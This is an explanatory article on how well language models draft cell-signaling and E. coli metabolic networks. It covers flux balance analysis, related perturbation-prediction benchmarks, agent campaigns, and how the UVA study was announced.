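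The scoring, however, was stricter. The researchers' program turned each answer into a column of numbers, negative for substrates and positive for products, and counted a reaction as recovered only if its metabolites and their amounts exactly matched a reaction in the reference. An answer with one ADP instead of two in the equation above would count as a miss. So would an answer in which malate, a small acid, enters the cell with one proton, because the reference has two.

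Some correct answers could also be counted as wrong. The reference splits the work of the enzyme aconitase into two steps, so a language model that gave the usual one-step summary would miss both. Reversibility labels did not affect this part of the test.

### What the language models recovered

The language models recovered 42 to 60 of the 66 reactions (63.63% to 90.90%). Claude and Gemini were accurate on glycolysis and the TCA cycle but did poorly on the reactions that bring the small acids malate and fumarate into the cell. GPT missed a few steps in both pathways, including those catalyzed by phosphoglycerate kinase (PGK) and phosphoglycerate mutase (PGM). It also missed lactate dehydrogenase, which makes or consumes lactate, and the transport of lactate across the membrane.

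GPT-5.2 Pro missed the reactions of PGK and PGM, two of the ten steps of glycolysis. Glycolysis is one of the most widely taught pathways in biology, so GPT probably wrote these reactions in the opposite direction from the reference rather than failing to recall them.

BiGG's file has eight of the ten steps in the order in which a cell breaks down sugar. The two exceptions are PGK and PGM. For PGK, the file has

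$$\text{3-phosphoglycerate}+\text{ATP}\rightarrow\text{1,3-bisphosphoglycerate}+\text{ADP}$$

whereas a textbook account of glycolysis has the same equation from right to left. Both are correct, since the reaction is reversible. But reversing an equation changes the sign of every number in its column, and a program that compares the numbers exactly would find no match. The file also has lactate dehydrogenase in the opposite direction from fermentation, the process for which it is best known.

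Tewari and colleagues don't mention whether their program allowed for reversed equations. If it didn't, GPT's reported recall is too low, and some of its networks may have failed in simulation only because the program had discarded correct reactions. The TCA cycle offers a simple check, because only one of its steps, carried out by succinyl-CoA synthetase, is written backward in the file. If direction is the problem, that step should be among those counted as missed.

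### How flux balance analysis works

The researchers used flux balance analysis to test whether the networks could support growth. *What is flux balance analysis?* (Orth, Thiele and Palsson, 2010) describes the method as a way of analyzing the flow of metabolites through a network. A reaction's flux is the rate at which it runs. The method doesn't require enzyme speeds, many of which are unknown.

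The modeler first puts the network into a table called the stoichiometric matrix, *S*. Each row is a metabolite and each column a reaction. The entries are the amounts, negative for a substrate, positive for a product and zero for a metabolite that doesn't take part. The fluxes form a list, *v*. The calculation is then

$$\text{maximize } v_{growth}\quad\text{subject to}\quad Sv=0,\quad l\le v\le u$$

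The steady-state condition, *Sv* = 0, means that the cell produces each metabolite as fast as it uses it, so nothing builds up or runs out. The bounds *l* and *u* limit each flux. A reversible reaction has a negative lower bound, so it can run backward, while an irreversible one has a lower bound of zero.

In the model, growth is an artificial reaction that uses up the cell's building blocks in fixed proportions. *Simultaneous application of enzyme and thermodynamic constraints to metabolic models* explains that many sets of fluxes usually meet all the conditions because a network has more reactions than metabolites. Linear programming, a standard optimization method, finds a set with the fastest possible growth.

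### One missing reaction

Suppose an invented cell has four reactions. It imports sugar (*v*₁), splits each sugar into two pieces (*v*₂), builds new cell material from the pieces (*v*₃) and burns some of them to stay alive (*v*₄). With one row for sugar and one for the pieces, the matrix is

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1&0&0\\0&2&-1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

The steady-state condition gives two equations:

$$v_1-v_2=0,\qquad 2v_2-v_3-v_4=0$$

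The cell can import up to 10 units of sugar per hour. It splits each unit into two pieces and has to burn at least 5 pieces. At best, it imports all 10 units, gets 20 pieces and burns 5, which leaves 15 for growth.

If a language model omits the splitting reaction, *v*₂ disappears from both equations. The first becomes *v*₁ = 0. Sugar can't enter, because the cell can't use it and it would pile up. The second becomes *v*₃ + *v*₄ = 0, so the cell can neither grow nor burn anything. But it has to burn at least 5 pieces, so no set of fluxes meets all the conditions, and the program reports that the problem is infeasible. Without the minimum on burning, it would report a growth rate of zero. Either way, the simulated cell is dead, even though the language model got the other three reactions right.

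### Growth on 14 carbon sources

Tewari and colleagues simulated growth on 14 substances, each as the cell's only source of carbon. The substances were two sugars (glucose and fructose), two amino acids (glutamine and glutamate), ethanol, acetaldehyde, and eight small acids: formate, acetate, lactate, pyruvate, fumarate, malate, succinate and alpha-ketoglutarate. The cell could take in up to 10 units of the substance being tested. Any growth rate above one millionth counted as growth.

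The researchers used pruned networks, as in the main signaling test. They then added the growth reaction and the other reactions that have no gene, because the language models could not supply them.

For comparison, the researchers used EcoCyc's records of whether a standard laboratory strain grows on each substance at 37 °C with oxygen. EcoCyc classifies the results as growth, weak growth, no growth or inconclusive. For ethanol, they added two papers reporting that *E. coli* can't live on it without genetic engineering.

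Most of the language models' networks were infeasible or predicted no growth on any of the 14 sources. A few of the Gemini and Claude replicates had accuracy close to that of the reference model. The main text gives no percentages for either group.

The reference model is probably not perfect on this test. Its reactions convert ethanol to acetaldehyde and then to acetyl-CoA, a central building block, so it should predict growth on ethanol. Real cells may have the genes for such a route but not make enough of the enzymes, and flux balance analysis does not account for enzyme levels. Formate is the only source that no reaction in the model can use, apart from transport, so it should be the only one on which the model predicts no growth.

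A network can score well without distinguishing finely between foods. If ethanol and formate were the only two of the 14 foods that don't support growth in the experimental data, the reference model would be right about 13. A network that predicted growth on every food would be right about 12, and one that never predicted growth would be right about two. The high-scoring replicates mainly show that a language model can sometimes produce a complete, connected network.

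That is still impressive, because it requires getting dozens of chemical equations exactly right from a list of genes. It also suggests that a scientist could run the same prompts many times and discard every network that can't grow on glucose, which a computer can check almost instantly. Signaling networks have no equally simple test for obvious failures.

### Why most networks could not grow

Missing reactions matter more here than in the signaling networks, where a broken path affects only the experiments that depend on it. The growth reaction in the *E. coli* model needs 12 carbon-containing building blocks, as well as ATP and other helper molecules, and the cell can't grow unless it can make all of them.

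GPT's two missing steps in glycolysis are an example. One of the building blocks is 3-phosphoglycerate, which takes part in only three of the model's reactions: PGK, PGM and growth. With the amounts from the file, its steady-state equation is

$$-v_{PGK}+v_{PGM}-1.496\,v_{growth}=0$$

If a network lacks both PGK and PGM, the only solution is a growth rate of zero on each of the 14 sources, even if the other 64 reactions are all correct.

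A single missing reaction can stop the simulated cell from growing. Several of the cell's building blocks contain phosphorus, and the metabolic model has only one reaction that brings phosphate into the cell. In the reference, a proton enters with the phosphate. If a language model left out the proton, the strict matching rule would discard the reaction, and the cell couldn't grow on anything. Tewari and colleagues don't describe how often such small errors occurred.

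Even with the best recall, a network can easily fail. If growth on glucose depends on 25 of the 66 reactions and a network lacks six reactions at random, the chance that it still has all 25 is only about 5%. That is consistent with a few networks working and many failing, although the real gaps weren't random. For instance, the poor results for malate and fumarate transport can't explain why some of Claude's and Gemini's networks failed on every source, because those reactions matter only when malate or fumarate is the food.

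Researchers who build metabolic models expect gaps in a first draft. *MetaGEM* (2026) calls them inevitable and fills them by adding the smallest necessary set of reactions from a database. Tewari and colleagues don't report trying this. Counting the repairs each network needed would have been more informative than testing the unrepaired drafts, because a draft two reactions short of working is much more useful than one 20 short.

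Wrong reversibility labels could also have stopped growth. The researchers ignored the labels when they calculated recall but used them to set the bounds for the simulation. When a cell lives on acetate or succinate, it has to run much of glycolysis backward to make the sugars it needs as building blocks. If a language model labeled one of those steps as irreversible, the cell could still grow on glucose and fructose but on none of the other sources. A network with all 66 reactions could therefore fail most of the test.

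The opposite mistake, labeling an irreversible reaction as reversible, can let a simulated cell make ATP without any food. Phosphofructokinase uses ATP to attach a phosphate to a sugar, and another enzyme, fructose-bisphosphatase, removes it. Both reactions are irreversible in the reference. If a language model labeled both as reversible, the cell could run them backward in a loop that produces ATP. Tewari and colleagues don't report how many labels were right, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from wrong labels and how much from missing reactions.

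Many networks were infeasible, instead of merely failing to grow, because the *E. coli* model, like the invented cell, has to burn a minimum amount of energy. If a network can't make enough ATP to meet that minimum, the calculation has no solution. BiGG's file sets the minimum at 8.39 millimoles of ATP per gram of dry cell weight per hour. According to BioNumbers' *ATP consumption associated with non-growth maintenance under conditions of aerobic growth*, this figure comes from fitting data on *E. coli* growing on glucose with oxygen.

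But the demand is probably not why the networks failed. Glycolysis yields two ATP per glucose, so 10 units of glucose supply 20 even without respiration, more than twice the minimum. BiGG Models' *ATPM* entry for a larger *E. coli* model has a lower minimum of 3.15. Using that figure, or zero, would help only networks that can make a little ATP and all of the building blocks. Most of the others would change from "infeasible" to "no growth", which counts as the same prediction in this test.

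### An unusually well-known bacterium

Tewari and colleagues caution that the high recall may reflect how much scientists have written about *E. coli*, and that language models may do worse on organisms that have been written about less. *E. coli* is close to the best case for a language model. According to *Current status and applications of genome-scale metabolic models*, the first model of its whole metabolism dates to 2000 and has had at least four official updates. The latest of these, iML1515, was 93.4% accurate in predicting which genes the bacterium needs across 16 carbon sources.

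The core model is also teaching material. BRENDA's *Browse all models* describes it as intended for senior undergraduates and first-year graduate students. *Primer on Flux Balance Analysis and its applications*, by Orth, Thiele and Fleming, uses it for a series of exercises, including one on growth on different nutrients. The language models may therefore have learned from copies of the reference network, or even from worked versions of the test.

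Memorization is a bigger concern here than for the heart-cell networks, because the researchers asked for answers in the notation of BiGG, the database that contains the reference. Claude's and Gemini's success with PGK and PGM may reflect memorization. If the program did require equations in the same direction as the file, both models must have written those two steps backward, as BiGG does. The enzyme's name could explain this for PGK, since a kinase normally takes phosphate from ATP, but familiarity with BiGG seems a more likely explanation for PGM.

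## Would newer models, tools or direct questions give better predictions?

A newer language model would probably draw a somewhat better signaling network, judging by the two rounds of the UVA study, but the network would still have too many gaps to simulate well. Other researchers have instead asked language models directly what a perturbation does, trained models on measurements from cells, or let language models run experiments. These approaches usually beat guessing, but often not by much, and simple statistical methods have been surprisingly hard to beat.

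### The 2025 and 2026 rounds

The table shows the highest scores Tewari and colleagues reported in each round. The first round used GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7, and the second used GPT-5.2 Pro, Gemini 3.0 Pro-Preview and Claude Opus 4.6.

| Reference network | Recall, 2025 | Recall, 2026 | Validation accuracy, 2025 | Validation accuracy, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertrophy | 58.12% | 63.87% | 26.32% | 33.33% |
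| Fibroblast activation | 50.00% | 60.49% | 21.69% | 21.69% |
| Mechanosignaling | 48.26% | 64.53% | 5.81% | 14.53% |

The top scores rose by 11 reactions and eight experiments for hypertrophy, and by 28 reactions and 15 experiments for mechanosignaling. The best fibroblast answer gained 17 reactions, but the best simulation matched no more experiments than before. That can easily happen if the new reactions are on paths that still have a gap elsewhere.

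The weakest answers improved less consistently. The lowest recall rose from 27% to 38% for hypertrophy and from 24% to 29% for mechanosignaling, but fell from 26% to 24% for fibroblast activation. The lowest validation scores were the same in both rounds, probably because those networks predicted no changes.

The switch from free text to structured output may have raised the scores by itself, so the scores aren't a clean measure of progress. The new prompt also asked for "plausible interactions", which may have encouraged longer answers.

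For hypertrophy, the format probably made little difference to the top score. Claude 3.7 had the highest recall in 2025, and Amanfu's ReconBench rerun got nearly the same figure with a different program for reading the answers. The rise from 58% to 64% is therefore probably a real but modest improvement. The other two networks have no similar check. Running the 2025 models with the 2026 prompts would separate the effect of the format from that of the newer models, but Tewari and colleagues don't report doing this.

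Tewari and colleagues used the newer models partly because the second peer reviewer had complained about "legacy models" and asked for ChatGPT 5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5. They used the GPT generation the reviewer wanted, and newer versions of Claude and Gemini than the reviewer had named. The study was soon out of date again. In August 2026, the month after its final version appeared, *BixBench3* (2026), a computational biology benchmark, already included GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

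The reviewer's complaint was fair, but the newer models had much the same weaknesses as the older ones. In both rounds, the models did well on receptors and familiar pathways but badly on gene regulation.

If the next generation brought the same gains in recall again, the best answers would contain about 70% of the hypertrophy reactions, 71% of the fibroblast reactions and 81% of the mechanosignaling reactions. Assuming a language model recovers each link independently, it would recover all the links in a five-link path between 16% and 34% of the time, compared with 8% to 11% now. Most paths of that length would still be missing at least one link. Two rounds are too few to establish a trend, so the gains could be larger or smaller.

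### Asking for the outcome

A direct question avoids the problem of broken paths, because a language model trained on a paper reporting that isoproterenol raises ANP could answer correctly without knowing any of the links between the two.

The UVA researchers could have turned their 369 test experiments into questions with three possible answers: increase, decrease or no change. The language models would probably have matched more than 6–33% of the results, but the score would be hard to interpret because the experiments come from papers published by 2017. The models might only be recalling those results, while scientists need predictions for experiments that nobody has done.

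*Contextualizing biological perturbation experiments through language* (Wu, Littman and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test called PerturbQA that is harder to answer from memory. It uses experiments in which researchers turned down one gene at a time with CRISPR interference (CRISPRi), then measured the activity of thousands of other genes in individual cells. For a pair of genes, a method has to predict whether turning down one changes the activity of the other and, if so, in which direction. Only about 3% of the pairs in the test are known to interact physically, so most answers aren't simply listed in a database.

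Wu and colleagues scored the methods by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC for direction is the chance that a method gives a higher score to a gene that rises in an experiment than to one that falls. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1. The ranges below cover five datasets from four human cell lines.

| Method | Does the gene change? | In which direction? |
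|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, asked for an answer without explanation | 0.50–0.52 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, with descriptions of the genes | 0.48–0.51 | 0.45–0.53 |
| Results of similar experiments, without a language model | 0.55–0.64 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B, with descriptions and similar experiments (SUMMER) | 0.58–0.61 | 0.62–0.69 |

Llama 3 did no better than guessing when it had only the question, and adding descriptions of the genes didn't help. It improved when Wu and colleagues also gave it the results of experiments on related genes. Those results predicted whether a gene changes nearly as well without the language model, but they helped predict the direction of the change only when combined with it. Even then, the AUROC was 0.65, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect score.

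The researchers also read 300 of the model's explanations and found that it often confused cause and effect. Suppose gene C controls gene B and is also connected to gene A. Turning down B shouldn't affect A, because B comes after C. But the model often predicted a change anyway, because it had learned that the genes were related but not which came first. A network with correct arrows would prevent this mistake, so networks are still useful even when the model is asked directly.

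The main limitation of this evidence is that Llama 3 8B is a small model from 2024, much weaker than the ones in the UVA study. A later paper, *Progressive Multi-Agent Reasoning for Biological Perturbation Prediction* (2026), tried adding more reasoning by having several agents (language models with separate roles) work on each question together. They scored 0.60 to 0.68 on direction in four cell lines, against 0.62 to 0.66 for SUMMER, and the average hardly changed.

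#### Frontier models on genetic screens

*AssayBench* (De Brouwer, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about current models. The researchers, all at the biotechnology company Genentech, collected results from CRISPR screens. In a screen, scientists alter thousands of genes, typically one per cell, and look for "hits", the genes that affect an outcome such as survival or infection. Each language model received a description of a screen and listed 100 genes as the most likely hits.

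A hit near the top of the list earns more credit than one near the bottom. If *x*ᵢ is the relevance of the gene in position *i*, close to 1 for the strongest hits and 0 for a gene with no effect, the total credit is

$$\text{DCG}=\sum_{i=1}^{100}\frac{x_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

A hit with a relevance of 1 therefore gets a credit of 1 in first place, 0.5 in third and 0.15 in hundredth. De Brouwer and colleagues divided each list's total credit by that of an ideal list, then rescaled the result so that a random list scores 0 and the ideal list scores 1. For example, if a random list gets 20% of the ideal credit and a model's list gets 36%, the model's score is (0.36 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.20.

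On 334 test entries, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.157 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.147. Neither model had special training for the task, and both did better than Biomni, a biomedical agent with access to tools, which scored 0.108. However, Biomni ran on the older Claude 4, so its lower score doesn't show that tools are useless.

A much simpler method, which listed the genes that had most often been hits in earlier screens of the same broad type, came close with a score of 0.133. Its plain precision was 22.0%, against Gemini's 22.3%. Much of its success came from screens for cell growth and survival, because the same essential genes are hits in many of them. In other kinds of screen, the right answer depends more on the particular cell and experiment, as it does in the heart-cell tests.

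Experimental noise doesn't fully explain Gemini's low score. De Brouwer and colleagues took 32 screens that appeared to be repeats of one another and used the top genes in one screen to predict those in its partner. These predictions scored nearly twice as high as Gemini's on the same screens. A model that captured the cells' biology well enough should therefore be able to do much better.

Some of Gemini's success may also come from memory. It scored higher on screens from frequently cited papers, and the language models' scores dropped on 19 screens from recent publications. The models still did better than the other methods on those screens, so memory can't explain all of their success. De Brouwer and colleagues also found that all the models listed too many genes associated with disease, probably because scientists write about them often. A similar bias could explain why the models in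 the UVA study recovered famous pathways but missed reactions specific to heart cells.

Even a correct direct answer leaves out the mechanism that a network provides. If a language model correctly predicts that a drug will shrink a heart cell, a scientist may still need to know how the drug does this to choose the next experiment or anticipate side effects. *PertReason* (2026) therefore introduces a benchmark that grades the proposed mechanism along with the outcome, and reports failures that would not show up if only outcomes were scored.

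### Models trained on cell data

Another option is to train a model on measurements from cells instead of text. Researchers call the long-term goal a virtual cell, a model that could replace many laboratory experiments. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organization, runs an annual competition to measure progress toward it.

In 2025, the competitors had to predict how human embryonic stem cells respond when CRISPRi turns down a gene. The organizers had tested 300 genes. According to *PRiMeFlow* (2026), competitors could train on the results for 150 of them, and the rest were for testing.

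More than 1,200 teams took part in the Virtual Cell Challenge. According to Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*, the models did not yet consistently outperform naive baselines across all the metrics. Almost all did worse than the baseline on mean absolute error, the average distance between predicted and measured gene activity. They did better at distinguishing the effects of different genes and identifying which genes' activity would change.

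The winning team, from BioMap Research, combined a neural network with ordinary statistics, including how often each gene had changed in the training experiments. The team explained that purely AI-based methods had not consistently beaten statistical ones. Turbine, a competing company, describes in *How did we get a regression model to the top* (2025) how it came 15th with a simple type of model first published in 1970.

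The competition also showed how much results depend on the scoring. One metric tested whether each prediction was closer to the real effect of its own gene than to the effects of other genes. Competitors found they could raise this score by making all their predicted changes larger, though this didn't make the predicted sizes more accurate.

In a 2025 paper in *Nature Methods*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders concluded that deep learning did not yet outperform simple linear baselines at predicting the effects of altered genes. Miller and colleagues replied in a preprint that these models do outperform uninformative baselines if the metrics are well calibrated. Both could be right, because an uninformative baseline, which makes no useful distinction between altered genes, is much easier to beat than a linear one, which can learn from data. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026), which cites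 both papers, reports that the choice of metric can reverse the ranking of models that predict drug responses.

The 2026 competition was harder. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), competitors had to predict responses in six cell lines without seeing any perturbation results from them. They received only measurements of the untreated cells and a list of genes. This is closer to the situation of a scientist studying a cell type that is hard to experiment on, such as human heart muscle.

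These models couldn't be evaluated with the UVA test as it stands. They predict gene activity after a gene is turned down, but the heart-cell experiments also involve hormones, drugs and stretch, and many measure a protein's activity or the cell's size. A virtual-cell model would first need training data on those perturbations and outcomes.

### Letting language models experiment

The UVA researchers asked the models to draft a network from memory. A scientist would also run experiments and use the results to correct the draft. Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab*, tested whether language models can do this in a simulation.

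Their benchmark, SciGym, uses published computer models of biological systems. The researchers removed all the reactions from each model and replaced the names of the molecules with random codes, so that a language model couldn't rely on memory. The language model could then change the starting amount of a molecule, see how every molecule's level changed over time, and write code to analyze the results. After at most 20 rounds, it had to submit a complete set of reactions.

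Duan and colleagues ran this test on 137 small systems, each with fewer than ten reactions. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and two models that were also in the first round of the UVA study, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7. In the table below, a modifier is a molecule that affects a reaction without being used up, such as an enzyme.

| Language model | F1, ignoring modifiers | F1, including modifiers | Simulation error (0 is perfect) |
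|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.46 |

All the language models did better with experiments than without them, so they learned something from the results. But their performance fell quickly as the systems became larger. For Claude and GPT-4.1, the simulation error rose from about 0.1 with two reactions to 0.55 with ten, far fewer than the 191 reactions in the hypertrophy network.

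In SciGym, Claude recovered 44% of the links between the molecules a reaction consumes and those it produces, but only 4% of the links between consumed molecules and modifiers, and 9% of those between modifiers and products. A modifier affects a reaction without being used up. For example, protein kinase A attaches a phosphate group to CREB and can then act on another molecule. The trouble with modifiers is especially relevant to signaling, because many arrows in the heart-cell networks represent effects of this kind.

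SciGym was harder than the UVA test in one way, because its codes kept the models from using anything they might have known about the molecules. But it was much easier than real biology in other ways, since the models could measure every molecule at many time points without experimental error. A more useful test would provide both real gene names and experimental data, as scientists have both. The models in SciGym are from early 2025, so newer ones might do considerably better.

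Experiments are expensive, so it also matters how well a language model chooses them. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) introduces AssayLoop, a system that selects genes to test in a CRISPR screen, then uses the results to select more. On past screens, it found an average of 27.7% of the hits by testing 5% of the genes, compared with about 5% for random selection. The researchers trained AssayLoop specifically for this task and found that general-purpose frontier models made only limited use of earlier results.

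#### A month on the Virtual Cell Challenge

Agents can also build predictive models. *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in the 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge that agents developed over 34 days. The agents ran on several language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1, both newer than any in the UVA study. The agents wrote code, read papers, searched for public datasets and tested 4,550 candidate versions on a local imitation of the official scoring system.

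On the official scale, predicting the average response every time scores 0, and repeating the real experiment scores 1. The agents' entry rose from 0.104 to 0.234, while the median team on the leaderboard had 0.071. In the final test on three new cell lines, the agents' entry scored 0.220 and came 102nd out of 807 teams. The whole campaign cost about $7,700.

This is a good result for agents with fairly little human help, but the score is only about a fifth of the way from the average response to a repeated experiment. Wang and colleagues were also testing software some of them had developed, and a single campaign can't show how often the approach works.

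The agents needed feedback from official results to improve. Their local scoring system was misleading at first, with a correlation of only 0.24 with the official score. They rebuilt it as official results came in, and later versions reached about 0.8. The largest single improvement came after a researcher noticed that one of the six official metrics had stayed at zero in every entry, so the agents couldn't tell whether they were getting better or worse at predicting the size of an effect. The agents added a finer measure of the error, and their next big advance raised the official score from 0.134 to 0.179.

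Studying the literature and public code, at the researcher's request, also helped the system. It found that its predictions made the effects of different genes look too similar, and correcting this led to another new best score. The campaign suggests that the UVA test would be worth repeating with a search tool and a chance to test drafts. However, the agents were building a statistical predictor, not a map of reactions that a biologist could inspect.

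### The proposed improvements

Tewari and colleagues suggest three ways to get better networks: combining language models with human curation, developing specialized AI models, and using some agents to propose reactions and others to review them. They don't report trying any of these.

The first peer reviewer argued that the paper's key contribution should have been concrete recommendations for building specialized language models, and called these "completely absent". The published version mentions specialized models but doesn't explain how to train them or on what data. The researchers answered the reviewer's four numbered objections but not this one. The reviewer was right that the advice is thin, though a benchmark can be useful without explaining how to build models that do better on it.

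#### Specialized models

Evidence for specialized models is mixed. In *AssayBench*, general-purpose models clearly beat C2S-Scale, a language model with extra training on single-cell data. But the tested version had only two billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), so its small size may explain the result. When De Brouwer and colleagues gave a larger open model extra training on past screens, its score rose by 7%, from 0.121 to 0.129.

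Wu, Tang and colleagues (2026) give a more encouraging example in *PertMind*. They trained a general-purpose model with four billion parameters on measurements from a collection of about 100 million cells treated with drugs. For each combination of drug, cell line and gene, the model had to reason and then answer "up", "down" or "no change". It received a reward if the answer matched the measurement, and a smaller one for correctly predicting how related pathways responded.

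In five cell lines that were not in the training data, this small model matched or slightly outperformed a system built on Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro also produced better lists of genes when they were given the small model's short briefing on the biology of each screen in *AssayBench*. Briefings written for a different screen did not have the same effect, so the improvement apparently came from relevant biology and not just from a longer prompt. However, the researchers excluded ambiguous measurements from both training and testing, which makes the task easier than predicting the result of a new experiment.

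The same kind of training might work for drawing networks. A language model could propose reactions, a program could simulate them, and the reward could depend on how many experiments the simulation matched. The UVA software already does most of this, but three networks and 369 experiments are far too few to train on without the model memorizing the answers.

In *Hierarchical Molecular Language Models (HMLMs)*, Hays, Yu and Richardson (2025) took a different approach to heart fibroblasts, using the architecture behind large language models but treating molecules as the words and their interactions as the grammar. Richardson had also helped to build the fibroblast reference network in the UVA study. The three report that their model predicted changes over time better than traditional methods, especially when there were few measurements. However, the method starts from a network of interactions,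 so it addresses the simulation more than collecting reactions from papers.

#### Reviewing agents and human curators

Reviewing agents that approve or reject reactions can remove wrong ones but can't add missing ones, which caused most of the inaccuracy in the UVA simulations. Review would be more useful combined with repeated runs. The 30 combined hypertrophy answers contain 83% of the reference reactions, and reviewing agents could try to remove the mistakes while keeping those reactions. The agents would need access to papers, because an agent relying on the same memory as the model that proposed the reactions would probably approve many of the same errors.

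The multi-agent system that barely improved on SUMMER is related to this proposal, but its agents predicted the effects of altered genes, so its result is weak evidence against using agents to check a list of reactions.

Human curation is the most practical of the proposals, since a curator could start with the combined list today. The month-long campaign offers some indirect support, because Wang and colleagues found that people helped more by interpreting the official results than by suggesting methods, and that a few short messages a day were enough. Similarly, a biologist might notice that no signal reaches ANP in a simulation and ask a language model to look for the missing step.

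The number of reactions a language model gets right doesn't show whether using it saves time. Checking 300 uncited suggestions could take longer than starting with a good database. To test this, researchers could give two groups of curators the same unfinished network, let only one group use a language model, and compare the hours they spend and the number of experiments their finished network models predict.

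## How far does the result apply to biomedical research in general?

The UVA study tested language models on one research task, recalling how a cell's molecules act on one another in enough detail to run a simulation. UVA Health announced it as a test of language models for biomedical research, which is a much broader subject. In other studies from 2026, language models wrote code to analyze medical data and appraised scientific papers, sometimes about as well as human specialists.

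### The announcement and the paper

In the announcement, Barney writes that the language models were reasonably good at "knowing the parts catalog" of a cell. The researchers didn't test that, since they gave the models the parts, as a list of genes, and asked how they connect.

Barney also writes that the models correctly predicted how cells respond to disruptions "less than a third of the time". This is slightly wrong, because the best network matched 38 of 114 experiments, which is exactly a third. The bigger problem is that the language models only listed reactions, and a separate program ran the simulation that predicted how cells respond. A reader could easily think that someone asked Claude what a drug does to a heart cell and got a wrong answer at least two times out of three.

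The language models' networks scored highest on the hypertrophy experiments, which only involved adding a hormone or another outside signal. Barney's word for the drivers of disease, "disruptions," isn't quite right for these either. Saucerman's comment in the announcement about "drugs or gene mutations" fits the mechanosignaling test better, because most of its experiments blocked a node, but the best score on that test was 15%.

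The announcement's figure of "up to 65%" for the share of known reactions that the models recovered is correct, but it comes from the best single answer on the best of three networks. The worst answer contained 24% of them. For the simulations, Barney gives both ends of the range, 6% and 33%. Quoting only the top figure for reactions makes the gap between the two halves of the test look larger than it was.

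Barney probably meant the networks when he reported that the researchers describe the simulations as "moderately" accurate. In the paper, Tewari and colleagues apply "moderate accuracy" to the networks, and Barney's sentence comes right after the 65% figure. The phrase would also be a strange description of the simulations, which at best matched random guessing.

Barney also quotes a call for "rigorous human-created platforms" to organize and scrutinize what the models produce, but Tewari and colleagues write only "rigorous platforms". The extra word may come from an interview, but it changes the meaning, because Tewari and colleagues leave open whether people or software would do the checking. They also suggest having some AI agents review the reactions that other agents propose.

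The announcement names GPT, Gemini and Claude but not their versions. This is a serious omission because these products change every few months, so a reader can't tell whether the result applies to the model they use.

It also leaves out the *E. coli* experiment, which would have supported the main message and shown that the problem isn't limited to heart cells. The language models recovered up to 91% of the reactions, but most of the simulated bacteria still couldn't grow.

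### What the researchers said in public

Saucerman says in the announcement that language models can now find key aspects of a cell's communication networks but "still need help from humans". He adds that the models are improving quickly and could eventually help researchers understand biological systems more fully. Tewari notes that the models often missed reactions specific to certain heart cells, and says the study shows that AI predictions need rigorous testing. Dahl hopes the study will discourage people from "immediately using AI in new areas without checking".

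This is sensible advice, but no biologist corrected a draft network during the UVA experiment, so the researchers can't say how much correction a draft needs or whether the result would be worth the time. Other studies have measured the effect of human help, though on different tasks.

### Is "biomedical research" a fair name?

"Biomedical research" is too broad a description of what the researchers tested. It includes choosing a question, running experiments, analyzing data from patients, judging other people's papers and writing new ones. The study covers part of one activity in one field, systems biology. When *eLife* assessed the first version of the paper by Tewari and colleagues, it more accurately called the findings valuable "for a defined subfield".

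The paper's title, which refers to "biochemical networks", accurately describes its scope. Tewari and colleagues point out parts of cell signaling that their benchmark doesn't cover, including the differences between isoforms (variants of the same protein that can behave differently) and phase separation, in which molecules gather into droplets inside the cell. The hand-built networks don't represent these mechanisms, so the benchmark can't test a language model's knowledge of them.

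The other studies suggest that language models do better at some kinds of research than at others, so a narrow test may not be a good guide to the rest.

### Writing code for pregnancy data

*Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research* (Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues, 2026) used data from the DREAM challenges, in which teams build prediction models from shared data and organizers score them on data the teams haven't seen. The researchers gave eight language models one prompt for each of four tasks. Each prompt described the data, the outcome to predict and how to measure accuracy. The language models had to write a program that would fit a prediction model, test it and plot the result, once in R and once in Python.

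Four of the eight models, all small enough to run on a local computer, produced no working code. The other four were OpenAI's o3-mini-high and 4o, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0. They wrote 32 programs, 21 of which completed the analysis (14 of 16 in R and 7 of 16 in Python). The table compares the best of them with the human teams. Lower numbers are better for age. The score for preterm birth is the AUROC, so higher is better and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

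| Outcome to predict | Data | Best language-model code | Median team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gestational age (error in weeks) | RNA in the mother's blood | 5.42 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Gestational age (error in weeks) | Chemical tags on placental DNA | 1.12 | 2.5 | 1.24 |
| Preterm birth (AUROC) | Vaginal bacteria | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Early preterm birth (AUROC) | Vaginal bacteria | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

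The placenta result is impressive. The data had about 360,000 measurements for each of some 2,000 samples, and code from both 4o and DeepSeek R1 outperformed the winning team's model. 4o used ridge regression, a standard method that works well when there are far more measurements than samples. The winning team had built a more complicated model in several stages and used extra clinical information.

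Matching the median team on the other tasks is only weak evidence that the language models performed well. An AUROC of 0.57 is barely better than guessing, so neither the language model nor the typical team had a useful test for preterm birth. The best team also did far better than the language models on early preterm birth.

The comparison isn't quite like for like, and the differences don't all favor the same side. The "best language-model code" in each row is the best of up to eight programs, picked by its score on the test data, which makes the language models look better. But in three of the four tasks, the human teams could submit several times and see how accurate they were, while each language model had one try. The teams also used extra data to predict preterm birth. On the placenta task, neither side had any feedback from the test data.

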